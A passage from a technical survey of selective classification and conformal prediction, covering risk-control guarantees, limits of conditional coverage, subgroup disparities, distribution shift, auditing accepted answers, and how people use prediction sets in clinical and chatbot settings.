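Xu and colleagues prove that the accepted cases remain exchangeable if reordering the n + 1 cases would not change which ones the selection rule accepts. Their first version, SCRC-T, therefore includes the new input when it computes the acceptance threshold. To accept at least 70% of inputs, for instance, it sets the threshold so that at least 70% of the n + 1 cases pass. This step uses only their confidence scores, not their labels. SCRC-T then applies conformal risk control to the accepted calibration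 cases. The drawback is that it must recompute the threshold for every new input.

The printed counting rule for the second step contains a small error. With m accepted calibration examples, it allows ⌈(m + 1)α⌉ − 1 misses, but the proof of conformal risk control supports at most (m + 1)α − 1. When (m + 1)α is not a whole number, the rule permits one miss too many. At α = 0.10, the extra miss raises the error limit only to 10.1% with 700 accepted examples, but to 15.4% with 12. Rounding (m + 1)α down instead of up would correct the rule. The paper also describes a search for the acceptance threshold that gives the smallest sets, and notes that its main theorem does not cover the result of this search.

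The second version, SCRC-I, computes both thresholds once from the calibration set and keeps them. It gives up exchangeability after selection and relies on the fact that selective risk is joint error divided by acceptance rate. With confidence 1 − δ, it puts an upper bound on the joint error and a lower bound on the acceptance rate, and accepts a pair of thresholds if

upper bound on joint error ≤ α × lower bound on acceptance rate.

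Xu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and on more than 35,000 retinal photographs that clinicians had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. They compared both versions with accepting every input and with accepting inputs at random. Both versions met their targets for acceptance and error, and their sets were smaller for accepted inputs than for referred ones. With a 70% acceptance target and α = 0.10, SCRC-I had an error rate of 9.5% to 9.6% on CIFAR-10, depending on δ. On the retinal photographs, where the loss depended on how far apart the grades were, the average loss was 9.3% to 9.4%.

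The reported CIFAR-10 error rates are higher than the rule as printed would allow. The paper sets aside 10,000 images for calibration. With δ = 0.10 and only one pair of thresholds to test, the margins on joint error and acceptance rate are each about 1.4 percentage points. At 70% acceptance, the rule would allow an error rate of at most about 7.9% among accepted images, and testing more pairs would lower this limit. The reported results fit better with a version of the rule that omits the margin on joint error. If that version was used, the results do not show how cautious the proven method is.

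The method still gives accepted inputs sets rather than single answers. These sets averaged about 2.45 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.57 on the retinal photographs. The CIFAR-10 sets are surprisingly large, since the network that Geifman and El-Yaniv used in 2017 would have reached 90% set coverage with one label per image, even without referrals. The classifier in these experiments was probably much weaker.

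A user might try to get single answers by restricting the second step to the top class. The method could then no longer lower the error rate on accepted inputs by adding labels, and could only change which inputs it accepts. This brings back the original problem, because raising the threshold can raise or lower selective risk.

### Certifying the error rate and acceptance rate together

A valid guarantee on selective risk can be of little use if the system answers almost nothing. Yu and Liu's June 2026 preprint, *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, gives a guarantee that three bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ: selective risk is at most α, the acceptance rate is at least a minimum the user sets, and the expected benefit is at least a reported amount. The benefit is the value of the accepted outputs minus a fixed penalty for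 each referral.

The method requires a list of candidate settings, drawn up without looking at the calibration set. A setting can include a threshold for building the output as well as one for accepting the input. For each candidate, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the average balance of mistakes and correct answers over all calibration examples, counting each referral as zero.
2. Add a margin for sampling error to the average balance. The candidate fails if the total is above zero.
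3. Compute an exact binomial lower bound on the acceptance rate. The candidate fails if this is below the required minimum.
4. Compute a lower bound on the benefit.

The method returns the passing candidate with the highest lower bound on benefit, or reports that none is feasible. The margins account for all candidates at once, so choosing the best afterwards does not invalidate the guarantee. The balance in step 1 also works when selective risk rises and falls along the list of thresholds.

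The margin in step 2 comes from an empirical Bernstein bound, which, unlike Hoeffding's inequality, depends on how much the balance varies in the sample. If the system accepts 1% of inputs, the balance is zero for the other 99% and varies little. To get a margin on selective risk, we divide the margin on the balance by the acceptance rate, which multiplies a Hoeffding margin by 100. The low variation makes the main part of the Bernstein margin about 10 times smaller before this division, so the overall factor is about 10.

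Yu and Liu report that on ImageNet, their risk bound was about ten times tighter than another valid method's. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which the model labels every pixel, they could certify an acceptance rate 22 percentage points higher than with a Hoeffding bound. On ADE20K, another collection of labelled scenes, the Hoeffding bound did better.

These comparisons favour the new method because Hoeffding's inequality is a weak baseline at low acceptance rates. An exact binomial test on the accepted examples adapts to their number, and Yu and Liu acknowledge that bounds covering only selective risk can be tighter than theirs. In their comparison of earlier work, they also mark selective risk as not applicable to *Learn then Test*, although the ImageNet experiment in that paper set a limit on this quantity.

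In the 1,000-case example, the broader guarantee leads the system to answer fewer cases. The candidate thresholds are 0.98, 0.80 and 0.50, with α = δ = 0.10 and a minimum acceptance rate of 50%. At 0.80, the average balance is −0.023, but the margin is 0.047, so the threshold fails. At 0.98, the balance is −0.048 and the margin is 0.032, so the threshold passes and the system answers only group A. The fixed-order binomial test accepted both groups A and B on the same data. The joint method would need about 3,000 calibration cases in the same proportions to accept both.

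The calibration set must also contain at least 32 · ln(32m/δ) / r labelled examples, where m is the number of candidates and r is the required minimum acceptance rate. With 35 candidates, δ = 0.05 and a minimum acceptance rate of 1%, as in the ImageNet experiments, this is about 32,000 examples. With a minimum rate of 10%, it is about 3,200. Mehrtens and colleagues had 500 calibration images for HAM10K. A hospital with that many could not use the method at either rate, though it could still run a fixed-order test.

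## Where both guarantees stop: single cases, subgroups and changed data

When a hospital's classifier passes a fixed-order test, the guarantee applies to its accepted scans as a whole. It doesn't give a doctor the chance of error on the one scan she is reading, and the error rate for similar patients may be much higher than the average. In the 1,000-case example, the system that answers groups A and B has a selective risk of 7.3%, but it is wrong on 2% of cases in group A and 20% in group B. Set coverage varies between the groups in a similar way.

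*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges have 95% coverage. If patients under 25 make up no more than 5% of the clinic, the ranges could be wrong for every one of them and still meet the guarantee.

### Why no method can guarantee every input

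The doctor's patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for each input separately:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can achieve this for numerical outcomes without assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a version that also applies to classifiers. If a method meets the condition for every possible distribution, and the same exact input never occurs twice, then its set for any input contains every class with probability at least 1 − α. With five classes and α = 0.10, the sets would average at least 4.5 labels. The random rule described earlier does equally well without using the input.

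To prove this, we take any input x and any class y, however implausible, and a second population that differs from the first only in that a tiny share ε of its members are copies of x with class y. In the second population, an input equal to x always belongs to class y, so the set for x must contain y with probability at least 1 − α. But a sample of n examples includes one of the copies with probability at most nε, so the method almost always receives the same data from either population. Its set for x must therefore contain y with probability at least 1 − α − nε in the first population too, and ε can be as small as we like.

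The same argument sets an even stricter limit on single answers. For any class the system returns for x, there is a distribution under which that answer is always wrong. To guarantee a selective risk of at most α at every input, for every distribution, the system would have to refer every case.

One compromise is to require set coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. A crude way to get this is to run conformal prediction at error level αδ. Even if all the misses fall in one group of size δ, that group's miss rate is then at most α. With α and δ both at 0.10, set coverage must be 99% overall, which raises the average set size in the 1,000-case example from 1.15 labels to 2.70. Barber and colleagues prove, for numerical outcomes, that no method can do much better.

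The compromise fails because "every group" includes groups that nobody could recognise in advance. The top class is wrong in 137 of the 1,000 cases. If no two inputs are identical, those 137 count as a group, and the sets have to contain the true class for at least 90% of them.

These results show that nobody can prove from data alone that coverage holds for every input under every possible distribution. They do not show that a good classifier does badly on any particular patient, and the APS sets in the example reached 90% coverage in all three groups. Stronger assumptions can give approximate guarantees. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès that does this by assuming that the scores follow a mixture distribution.

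### Groups and classes named in advance

The guarantee can hold within each of a few groups if the user names the groups before calibration. The method computes a separate threshold for each group from that group's calibration examples. Within a group, the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, so the rank argument still applies.

In the 1,000-case example, separate thresholds at α = 0.10 give one label per case in group A, two in group B and all five in group C. (Three labels would cover 135 of the 150 calibration cases in group C, one short of the 136 that the formula requires.) The average set has 1.85 labels. If the user instead wants selective risk below 10% in each group, the system can answer only the cases in group A.

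Groups may overlap, as when a patient is both under 25 and a smoker. For this case, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group and give each patient the most cautious threshold that applies. This works well only if the collection of groups is simple relative to the number of calibration examples.

The groups can also be the true classes, so that the sets contain melanoma for at least 90% of melanomas. The method doesn't know the class of a new input, so it compares each candidate class with the calibration examples of that class. At α = 0.10, a class with fewer than nine calibration examples goes into every set. With 20 examples, the class's actual coverage still has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. If 2% of images show melanoma, collecting 20 melanomas takes about 1,000 labelled images, and 500 takes about 25,000.

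Without a separate threshold for each class, coverage can be low for rare classes. On the HAM10K skin images, Mehrtens and colleagues found that prediction sets met the coverage target overall, but coverage was above the target for nevi (moles) and below it for all six other conditions, including melanoma. They point out that this imbalance is the opposite of what a clinic would want.

They used the APS score, but making coverage more even across inputs does not make it even across classes. For skin marks like the one described earlier, a set containing only mole and age spot includes the true label 95% of the time but misses every melanoma.

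Mehrtens and colleagues also object that separate thresholds require a calibration set for each class or combination of patient attributes, and that a hospital with that many labelled images might do better to train the classifier on them.

When the classifier returns a single answer, the returned class is a convenient way to define groups because the user can see it. She might accept "melanoma" at a lower threshold than "mole", since a false alarm does less harm than a missed cancer. Each group needs its own accepted examples. To certify a 10% limit in five groups at once with 90% confidence, she can divide δ by five. Each group then needs at least 38 accepted examples without a mistake, compared with 22 for a single group.

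### Abstaining can widen gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that selective classifiers helped disadvantaged groups least, even though those groups had the most mistakes to remove. They tested five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, choosing tasks in which classifiers tend to learn a misleading shortcut. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does poorly on patients with fluid and no tube, whom a doctor may not have diagnosed yet.

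Raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets. The results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy were much worse:

- On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour, this group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more.
- On three datasets, including the chest X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half of the inputs. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

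Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across groups at random. The real classifiers did worse than the imaginary ones on the worst group. The misleading shortcut produces high-confidence mistakes, which a confidence threshold doesn't remove.

When Jones and colleagues retrained the classifiers with a method that equalises accuracy across groups before any abstention, raising the threshold improved accuracy in every group. The method requires group labels during training, which a developer may not have.

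Later work finds similar problems in decisions about people. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reports that abstaining on uncertain cases in an income-prediction task improved overall performance but left a gap of 0.4 in false negative rates between white men and black women. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) observes that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so their members are referred more often. Whether that hurts them depends on what happens after referral. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for deferring people it would rather not serve.

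A certified average does not show any of this, so a user who cares about a particular group has to measure the error rate and acceptance rate in that group.

### When the data change

Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. Suppose the system from the 1,000-case example moves to a clinic with harder cases: 300 in group A, 400 in group B and 300 in group C. The classifier's probabilities are still exactly right. At the old threshold of 0.80, the system answers 700 cases and gets 86 wrong, so its selective risk rises from 7.3% to 12.3%. Set coverage under the simplest score falls from 90.8% to 85.4%. Both figures are now outside the limits the user set.

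Mehrtens and colleagues measured such a loss on the CAMELYON17 tissue slides. They trained their networks on slides from three clinics and tested the prediction sets on slides from the other two, where coverage fell below the target. Coverage also missed the target on slides from the original three clinics when they resampled the test images to change the proportions of tumour and healthy tissue.

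The second result occurs because set coverage differs between classes. Suppose the sets contain the true class for 92% of moles and 52% of melanomas. If melanomas make up 5% of cases, overall set coverage is 90%. At a specialist clinic where they make up 25%, it falls to 82%. Using a separate threshold for each class prevents this drop, because if every class has 90% coverage, any mix of them does too. Separate thresholds don't help if the images within a class change, as they may with a new scanner.

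In the experiment, the prediction sets met their target again after recalibration on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics. However, every new site needs its own labelled sample, and a larger one if the hospital also wants separate thresholds for classes or patient groups.

If labels from the new site are unavailable, the user can sometimes reweight the old labeled cases. In 2019, Tibshirani, Candès and colleagues extended conformal prediction to calibration and test inputs with different distributions. Their method gives more weight to the kinds of calibration examples that have become more common. For the harder clinic, cases in group A get a weight of 0.5, those in group B 1.6 and those in group C 2. The weighted sets average 1.7 labels at the new clinic and contain the true class 91.4% of the time. The weighted selective classifier answers only cases in group A, which make up 30%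 of the new cases.

Weighting reduces precision. The 1,000 weighted cases carry about as much information as 719 unweighted ones, by a standard formula that divides the square of the weights' sum by the sum of their squares. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and that capping them generally introduces bias. Users also have to estimate the weights, and a full guarantee has to allow for the error in that estimate.

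Reweighting assumes that the relation between inputs and classes is unchanged and that every kind of new input already occurs in the calibration set. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) states both assumptions for its selective risk method. The method uses unlabelled cases from the new site and requires an upper limit on the weights, which was 2 in the example above. It issues no certificate if it cannot certify any threshold, and it does not count a system that answers nothing as a success. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) applies similar weights to selecting cases from a batch. Yu and Liu claim no protection against changed data for their joint certificate.

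Reweighting cannot correct for some changes in the data. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) separate ordinary mistakes from mistakes on altered inputs and mistakes on inputs whose true class is missing from the classifier's list. In the last case, every answer is wrong, and even a prediction set containing the full list misses the true class. If 5% of patients have a condition that is not on the list, 90% set coverage on the rest becomes 85.5% overall.

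A selective classifier can still avoid these errors if its confidence is low on unfamiliar inputs. Liang and colleagues found that the usual score, the highest class probability, is fragile here because multiplying a network's raw outputs by a constant can change how the score ranks inputs without changing the top class. They suggest using the gap between the two highest raw outputs, which ranked inputs more reliably in their experiments. They leave choosing a threshold under shift to future work, so they offer no guarantee.

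### Missing labels on accepted cases

Recalibration requires recent labels. When accepted predictions are used without review, a person examines and labels only the cases the system refers, so labels are missing for the accepted cases, where they are most needed.

In the 1,000-case example with a threshold of 0.80, all new labels come from group C. Suppose the classifier's accuracy on group B drops from 80% to 60%. The system then makes 112 mistakes in 850 answers, a selective risk of 13.2%, but the labels from group C show no change. Recalibrating on them would not help either, because none of those cases has a confidence score of 0.80 or more.

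This is the selective labels problem. Reweighting cannot solve it, because reweighting requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled, and accepted cases have none. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained only on the labelled cases has to extrapolate to the others and may get them wrong. In some applications, user ratings can stand in for the missing labels. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of a language model's answers to control selective risk, but a patient usually cannot rate a diagnosis this way.

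The general remedy is to check some accepted answers at random. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a small device that answers easy requests itself and sends hard ones to a server, which is also its only source of labels. The paper's method occasionally sends the server a request that the device could have answered. If it does so for 1% of requests, a faulty rule makes about 100 mistakes, on average, before the server exposes one. Over a million requests, this means up to about 10,000 extra referrals. Checking 0.1% requires a tenth as many extra referrals but lets through about ten times as many mistakes. The paper proves that no method can avoid this trade-off in general.

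### How many accepted answers to audit

Suppose the system receives 10,000 cases a month, in the same proportions as the 1,000-case example. It accepts 8,500 and refers 1,500. Each month, the user wants to confirm with 90% confidence that selective risk is at most 10%.

She could stop after auditing 22 answers if all were correct, but a system with a true selective risk of 7.3% would pass that audit less than one time in five. The audit has to be larger for an acceptable system to be likely to pass. With 550 accepted answers drawn at random, the exact binomial test allows up to 45 mistakes, and a system with a selective risk of 7.3% passes about four times in five. If accuracy on group B has dropped to 60%, the expected number of mistakes is 72, and the system almost never passes.

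The audit covers 6.5% of accepted answers. Including the 1,500 referrals, this means people examine 2,050 cases a month instead of 10,000. A stricter limit requires a larger audit. Certifying a 1% limit when the true rate is 0.5%, with the same chance of passing, requires auditing about 1,300 answers.

The user can also audit doubtful answers more often, as long as she records the probability of each audit and weights the results accordingly. Say she audits 250 of the 6,000 accepted cases in group A and 300 of the 2,500 in group B. Each audited case represents 24 cases in group A, or 8.33 in group B. If she finds 5 mistakes in group A and 60 in group B, she estimates 5 × 24 + 60 × 8.33 = 620 mistakes in 8,500 answers, or 7.3%. Without the weights, her estimate would be 65 mistakes in 550 audits, or 11.8%. The weighted estimate is as precise as one from a uniform sample of nearly 800, but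 the exact binomial test no longer applies, so she needs a bound that handles weights.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends random human audits as the default way to measure AI agents' errors when the budget allows. A model can predict the outcome of every case, and the audits correct its predictions. The estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, because the evaluator controls the probability that each case is audited. Audits prompted by complaints don't guarantee an unbiased estimate, because nobody knows how likely a given mistake is to cause a complaint.

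The binomial calculation assumes a fixed number of audits, so it is invalid if the user looks at the results every day and stops when they seem good enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives intervals that remain valid whenever the user stops, and lets the audit probability depend on earlier results. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) does the same for prediction sets under a limited labelling budget.

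Audits can also adjust the threshold as cases arrive. The method in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) reviews every case below the threshold and spot-checks each case above it with a small probability γ. A mistake found by a spot-check raises the threshold a lot, because it represents many others that the audits missed. A mistake found below the threshold lowers it slightly. With γ = 0.05, α = 0.10 and a step size of 0.01, the threshold rises by 0.17 in the first case and falls by 0.001 in the second.

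The guarantee holds however the data change, provided that reviewers always recognise mistakes. But α here limits the share of all the model's mistakes that escape review, which is different from both joint error and selective risk. In the 1,000-case example, with a threshold of 0.80 and no spot-checks, 62 of the 137 mistakes (45%) escape review, although selective risk is 7.3%.

The guarantee is also slow to take effect. The expected share of escaped mistakes differs from α by at most (1/step size + 1/γ) ÷ the expected number of mistakes. With the settings above, it takes 12,000 mistakes to guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, or about 88,000 cases at the example's error rate. A more accurate classifier would need more cases. Gibbs and colleagues propose a different error measure for systems that rarely make mistakes.

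## When a set of candidates serves the decision

A set of three classes is of little use to someone who must act on one class immediately. But many systems have a step between the output and the action where the whole set can be useful. A person may choose among the classes, the system may ask a question that separates them, or the user may find an action that suits them all.

In the 1,000-case example, with the simplest score and a 90% target, only the 150 sets in group C have two classes. A person who looked only at those sets, and always recognised the true class when it was there, would raise the number of right answers from 863 to 908. The true class is in 120 of the 150 sets and the classifier's top class is right in 75 cases, so she improves on the classifier if she picks correctly from more than 62.5% of the sets that contain the true class. With a 95% target, she has 400 sets to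 look at and has to pick correctly from about 74% of those that contain the true class.

### How people choose from a set

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this in a randomised trial with 450 paid participants from the general population. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds (ObjectNet), naming the emotion in a Reddit comment (GoEmotions), or deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to (Few-NERD). For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most probable classes and 50 saw a RAPS set. All participants could choose any class, including ones they weren't shown. The three-class lists and the RAPS sets had about the same set coverage, which participants knew.

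The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the typical spread among individuals. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Task | Classes | Top class right | Set coverage | Labels per set | Sets against no help | Three classes against no help | Sets against three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 20 | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
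| GoEmotions | 10 | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Few-NERD | 10 | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 0.3 on ObjectNet. Sets did not reliably save time. People with sets were clearly faster only on Few-NERD, and on GoEmotions people without help were fastest.

The trial had no group that saw only the top class, so it does not show that several candidates help more than one. Some of its results suggest that they don't. Sets had their largest advantage over the other conditions when they contained a single label. On GoEmotions, the model's top class was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people with sets and 55.4% for people with three classes. The top class was also right more often than people with sets on Few-NERD. People did better than the model only on ObjectNet, where they did so even without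 help.

Much of the loss on GoEmotions came from participants choosing wrongly from the set. The sets contained the true class 91.8% of the time, so in about a third of all trials the right answer was in the set but the participant picked another label. Longer sets made this worse. Accuracy fell to 56.9% when Cresswell and colleagues repeated the condition with a less well-tuned version of RAPS, whose sets averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49.

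Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared prediction sets with a single suggestion. They recruited 600 people, who each labelled 16 ImageNet photographs and could search the full list of 1,000 classes. They divided the participants equally among four conditions: no advice, the top class with its probability, the top ten classes with their probabilities, and a RAPS set with a 95% coverage target and no probabilities. Twelve of each person's 16 photographs had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost, and half of the photographs were hard for the model.

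Average accuracy was 41% without advice, 63% with one suggestion, 64% with ten and 66% with a set. The last three averages are close, but the results differed greatly between types of image.

| Photographs | Average labels per set | One suggestion | Ten suggestions | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, easy | 5.0 and 28.1 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Unaltered, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
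| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The first row combines photographs with shorter and longer sets. On easy photographs, altered or not, one suggestion did at least as well as a set. The top class was right for all of them, so the other labels could only distract. Sets did best on hard photographs. In the third row, the top class was wrong every time, and people who saw it did worse than people with no advice, who were right 23.6% of the time. The sets contained the true class for 90% of those photographs, though participants often failed to find it among 30 labels. In the last row, however, people without advice were right 52.2% of the time, and a list of about 91 labels did not improve on that.

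The overall average probably overstates the benefit of the sets, because easy and hard photographs were equally common in the study and three-quarters of the photographs were altered. Among 25,000 unaltered photographs that Zhang and colleagues held out, 56% had a set with at most one label, which is practically the same as a single suggestion. The sets' high coverage on altered photographs was also not guaranteed, since the calibration data contained none. However, the single suggestion came with a probability and the sets did not, which may explain part of the sets' disadvantage on easy photographs.

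### Confining people to the set

Participants in both trials could ignore the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared that freedom with a strict design in which people must choose from the set. The lenient version showed the same sets plus an "Other" option that opened the full list. The 2,751 participants gave 194,407 answers, sorting noisy photographs into 16 classes such as bear, bottle and bicycle. People on their own were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%.

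People were more accurate under the strict design at every competitive error level. To explain this, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared answers under the lenient design. Correct answers when the set lacked the true class were less common than wrong answers when the set contained it. This suggests an explanation but doesn't settle it, because the wrong answers include choices from inside the set, which the strict design would also have allowed.

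Requiring a person to choose from the prediction set caps her accuracy at the set coverage, apart from cases with an empty set, where she can choose any label. It also leaves her nothing to decide when the set has one label. In the 1,000-case example with a 90% target, this requirement would determine her answer in 850 cases, and that answer would be wrong in 62 of them. She is nominally in charge of those cases, but the system in effect uses the classifier's output without review.

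The error level therefore needs to suit the people who use the sets. A low α makes the sets longer and harder to choose from, while a high α excludes the true class more often. With m calibration examples there are only m different thresholds, and the paper's method searches for the best one while people work. The search assumes that someone who finds the true class in a longer set would also have found it in a shorter one that still contains it.

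Under this assumption, one answer reveals what would have happened at about half of the thresholds. Suppose a participant sees the set from the middle threshold and answers correctly. She would also have been right with every shorter set that contains the true class, and wrong with every shorter set that lacks it. If she answers incorrectly even though the set contains the true class, she would also have been wrong with every longer set. As a result, after t of T answers, the expected number of right answers lost during the search is at most of order √(t · log m · log T), compared with √(m · t · log T) for a standard search.

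Nobody can verify the assumption directly, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. The data do support a weaker version, because on all but the easy photographs, people were more accurate on average with shorter sets that contained the true class. A hospital would still have to repeat the measurement, because the participants were not experts and all the tasks came from one collection of everyday images.

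A strict system can also harm people who would have been right without it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) use conformal risk control to limit how often this happens. Under the same kind of assumption, a person who would have been right alone is harmed only when the set lacks the true class, so her unaided answers are enough to estimate the rate. The sets in the 1,000-case example miss the true class in 92 cases. If she would have got 70 of those right alone, the harm rate is 7%, and restricting her to the sets raises her accuracy only if it corrects more than 70 mistakes in the other cases. In two studies with people, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and harm.

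### Unequal gains between groups

Prediction sets can help some groups more than others, even when set coverage is the same for all. Suppose groups A, B and C in the example are groups of patients. With a separate threshold for each group and a 90% target, their sets contain one, two and five labels respectively. Group C's set is the full list of labels, so it doesn't help a doctor. With one threshold for everyone, group C's set coverage is only 80%, but the doctor can set aside three of the five classes.

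*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in randomised trials published by Cresswell and others in 2025, equalising set coverage across groups made the benefits of prediction sets less equal. Cresswell and colleagues proposed equalising average set size instead.

Liu and colleagues tested the proposal on more datasets, with language models in place of people. They measured how much the sets improved each group's accuracy compared with no set, and defined unfairness as the largest difference in improvement between two groups. More equal set sizes were associated with more equal gains, while equal coverage often made the gains less equal. A method that pools all the groups but calibrates a separate threshold for each cluster of similar classes often balanced usefulness and equal gains well.

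The language models reproduced the main ordering from the earlier human trials, in which separate thresholds for each group produced larger gaps than a common one. The models do not get tired or learn during a task, which makes the measurement cleaner but less like clinical work. Equal set size is not a sufficient goal either, because a developer could achieve it by adding useless labels to the sets of the group that already does well, which would narrow the gap without helping anyone.

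### Asking a question that separates the classes

In the trials, participants had to work out the right class themselves. Someone who gives a voice assistant a command already knows what she meant, so she can usually pick the right option if the assistant offers it. Clarifying questions are therefore one of the best uses for prediction sets.

den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, turn this idea into a rule for chatbots. The system builds a prediction set of possible intents for each request and then does one of three things:

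- If the set has one intent, the system acts on it.
- If the set has several intents, up to a limit, the system asks which one the user meant. A language model words the question, using the original request and the intents in the set.
- If the set is longer than the limit, the system asks the user to rephrase or hands the conversation to a person.

The chatbot's owner chooses the maximum number of options, and den Hengst and colleagues advise at most seven so that users can keep them in mind. The printed rule does not mention empty sets, which would lead to a question with no options. Treating them like sets over the limit would solve this. Sets over the limit can also flag requests that match none of the chatbot's intents.

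The choice of α determines how often the assistant asks and how often it acts wrongly without asking. The 1,000-case example gives these counts, with a limit of at least three options:

| Target | Acts at once | Of these, wrong | Asks a question | Of these, right intent missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 850 | 62 | 150 | 30 |
| 95% | 600 | 12 | 400 | 27.5 |

Raising the target prevents 50 wrong actions but adds 250 questions. If users always recognise their own intent, the 90% target resolves 120 of the 150 doubtful requests. Asking users only whether the top intent is right would resolve 75.

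Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over all requests, but the assistant asks questions about the harder ones. The paper is therefore not quite right to describe the question as guaranteed to contain the true intent at the chosen confidence. With the 90% target in the table, one question in five lacks the right intent. A "none of these" option lets the user report this, but nothing alerts her before the assistant acts on a wrong one-label set.

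den Hengst and colleagues compared their rule with three simpler ones on seven collections of requests, including one in Dutch from a bank. One listed the five most probable intents every time. Another listed every intent whose score was above 1 − α, without calibration. The third did the same, but listed the five most probable intents if no score was that high. They report that conformal sets did better in all cases. The measures were whether the set contained the right intent, how long it was and how often the system gave up, so the comparison does not show how often real users would have answered the question correctly.

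### Choosing an action that suits every class

Sometimes a decision is due before anyone can narrow the set down. A doctor may have to prescribe an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the bacterium. She can look for a drug that works acceptably against every bacterium in the set.

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, give this approach a theoretical basis. Let u(a, y) be the pay-off of action a when the true class is y. For each input, the user wants an action a(x) and a guaranteed minimum ν(x), such that

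P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Among all the policies that satisfy this, she wants the one with the highest average ν(X). The rule for choosing from a prediction set is to look up the worst pay-off that each action could have for a class in the set, and take the action whose worst pay-off is highest:

a(x) = the action that maximises min over y ∈ C(x) of u(a, y).

The guarantee follows from set coverage. The true class is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever it is, the actual pay-off is at least the worst pay-off among the classes in the set.

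Suppose the user knows only the sets and their coverage, and α is below 0.5. Kiyani and colleagues also prove that the user should then choose the action whose worst outcome over the classes in the set is best, because no other rule does better under the least favourable distribution consistent with the coverage. Intuitively, the true class could always be the one in the set that is worst for the chosen action, and the user has no information to rule this out.

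The other, more surprising result is that even a user who knows the true probabilities loses nothing by working through a prediction set, provided the set is designed for her decision. Suppose her best policy takes action a*(x) with guaranteed minimum ν*(x), and the set contains every class for which a*(x) yields at least ν*(x). Because the policy meets its guarantee, these sets contain the true class with probability at least 1 − α. Applying the worst-case rule to them also guarantees at least ν*(x).

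Both results depend on what the user wants. A user who wants the highest average pay-off and can trust the class probabilities should use them instead of a set, and choose the action with the highest expected pay-off. The theory also assumes that she can write down her pay-offs in advance and that they depend only on the action and the true class. The guarantee, like set coverage, holds on average over all inputs.

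Take a patient from group B, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for bacteria 1, 2 and 3. With a 95% target and the simplest score, the set contains bacteria 1 and 2. The pay-offs are invented:

| Drug | Bacterium 1 | Bacterium 2 | Bacterium 3 | Worst in the set | Expected pay-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 89.5 |
| Broad | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

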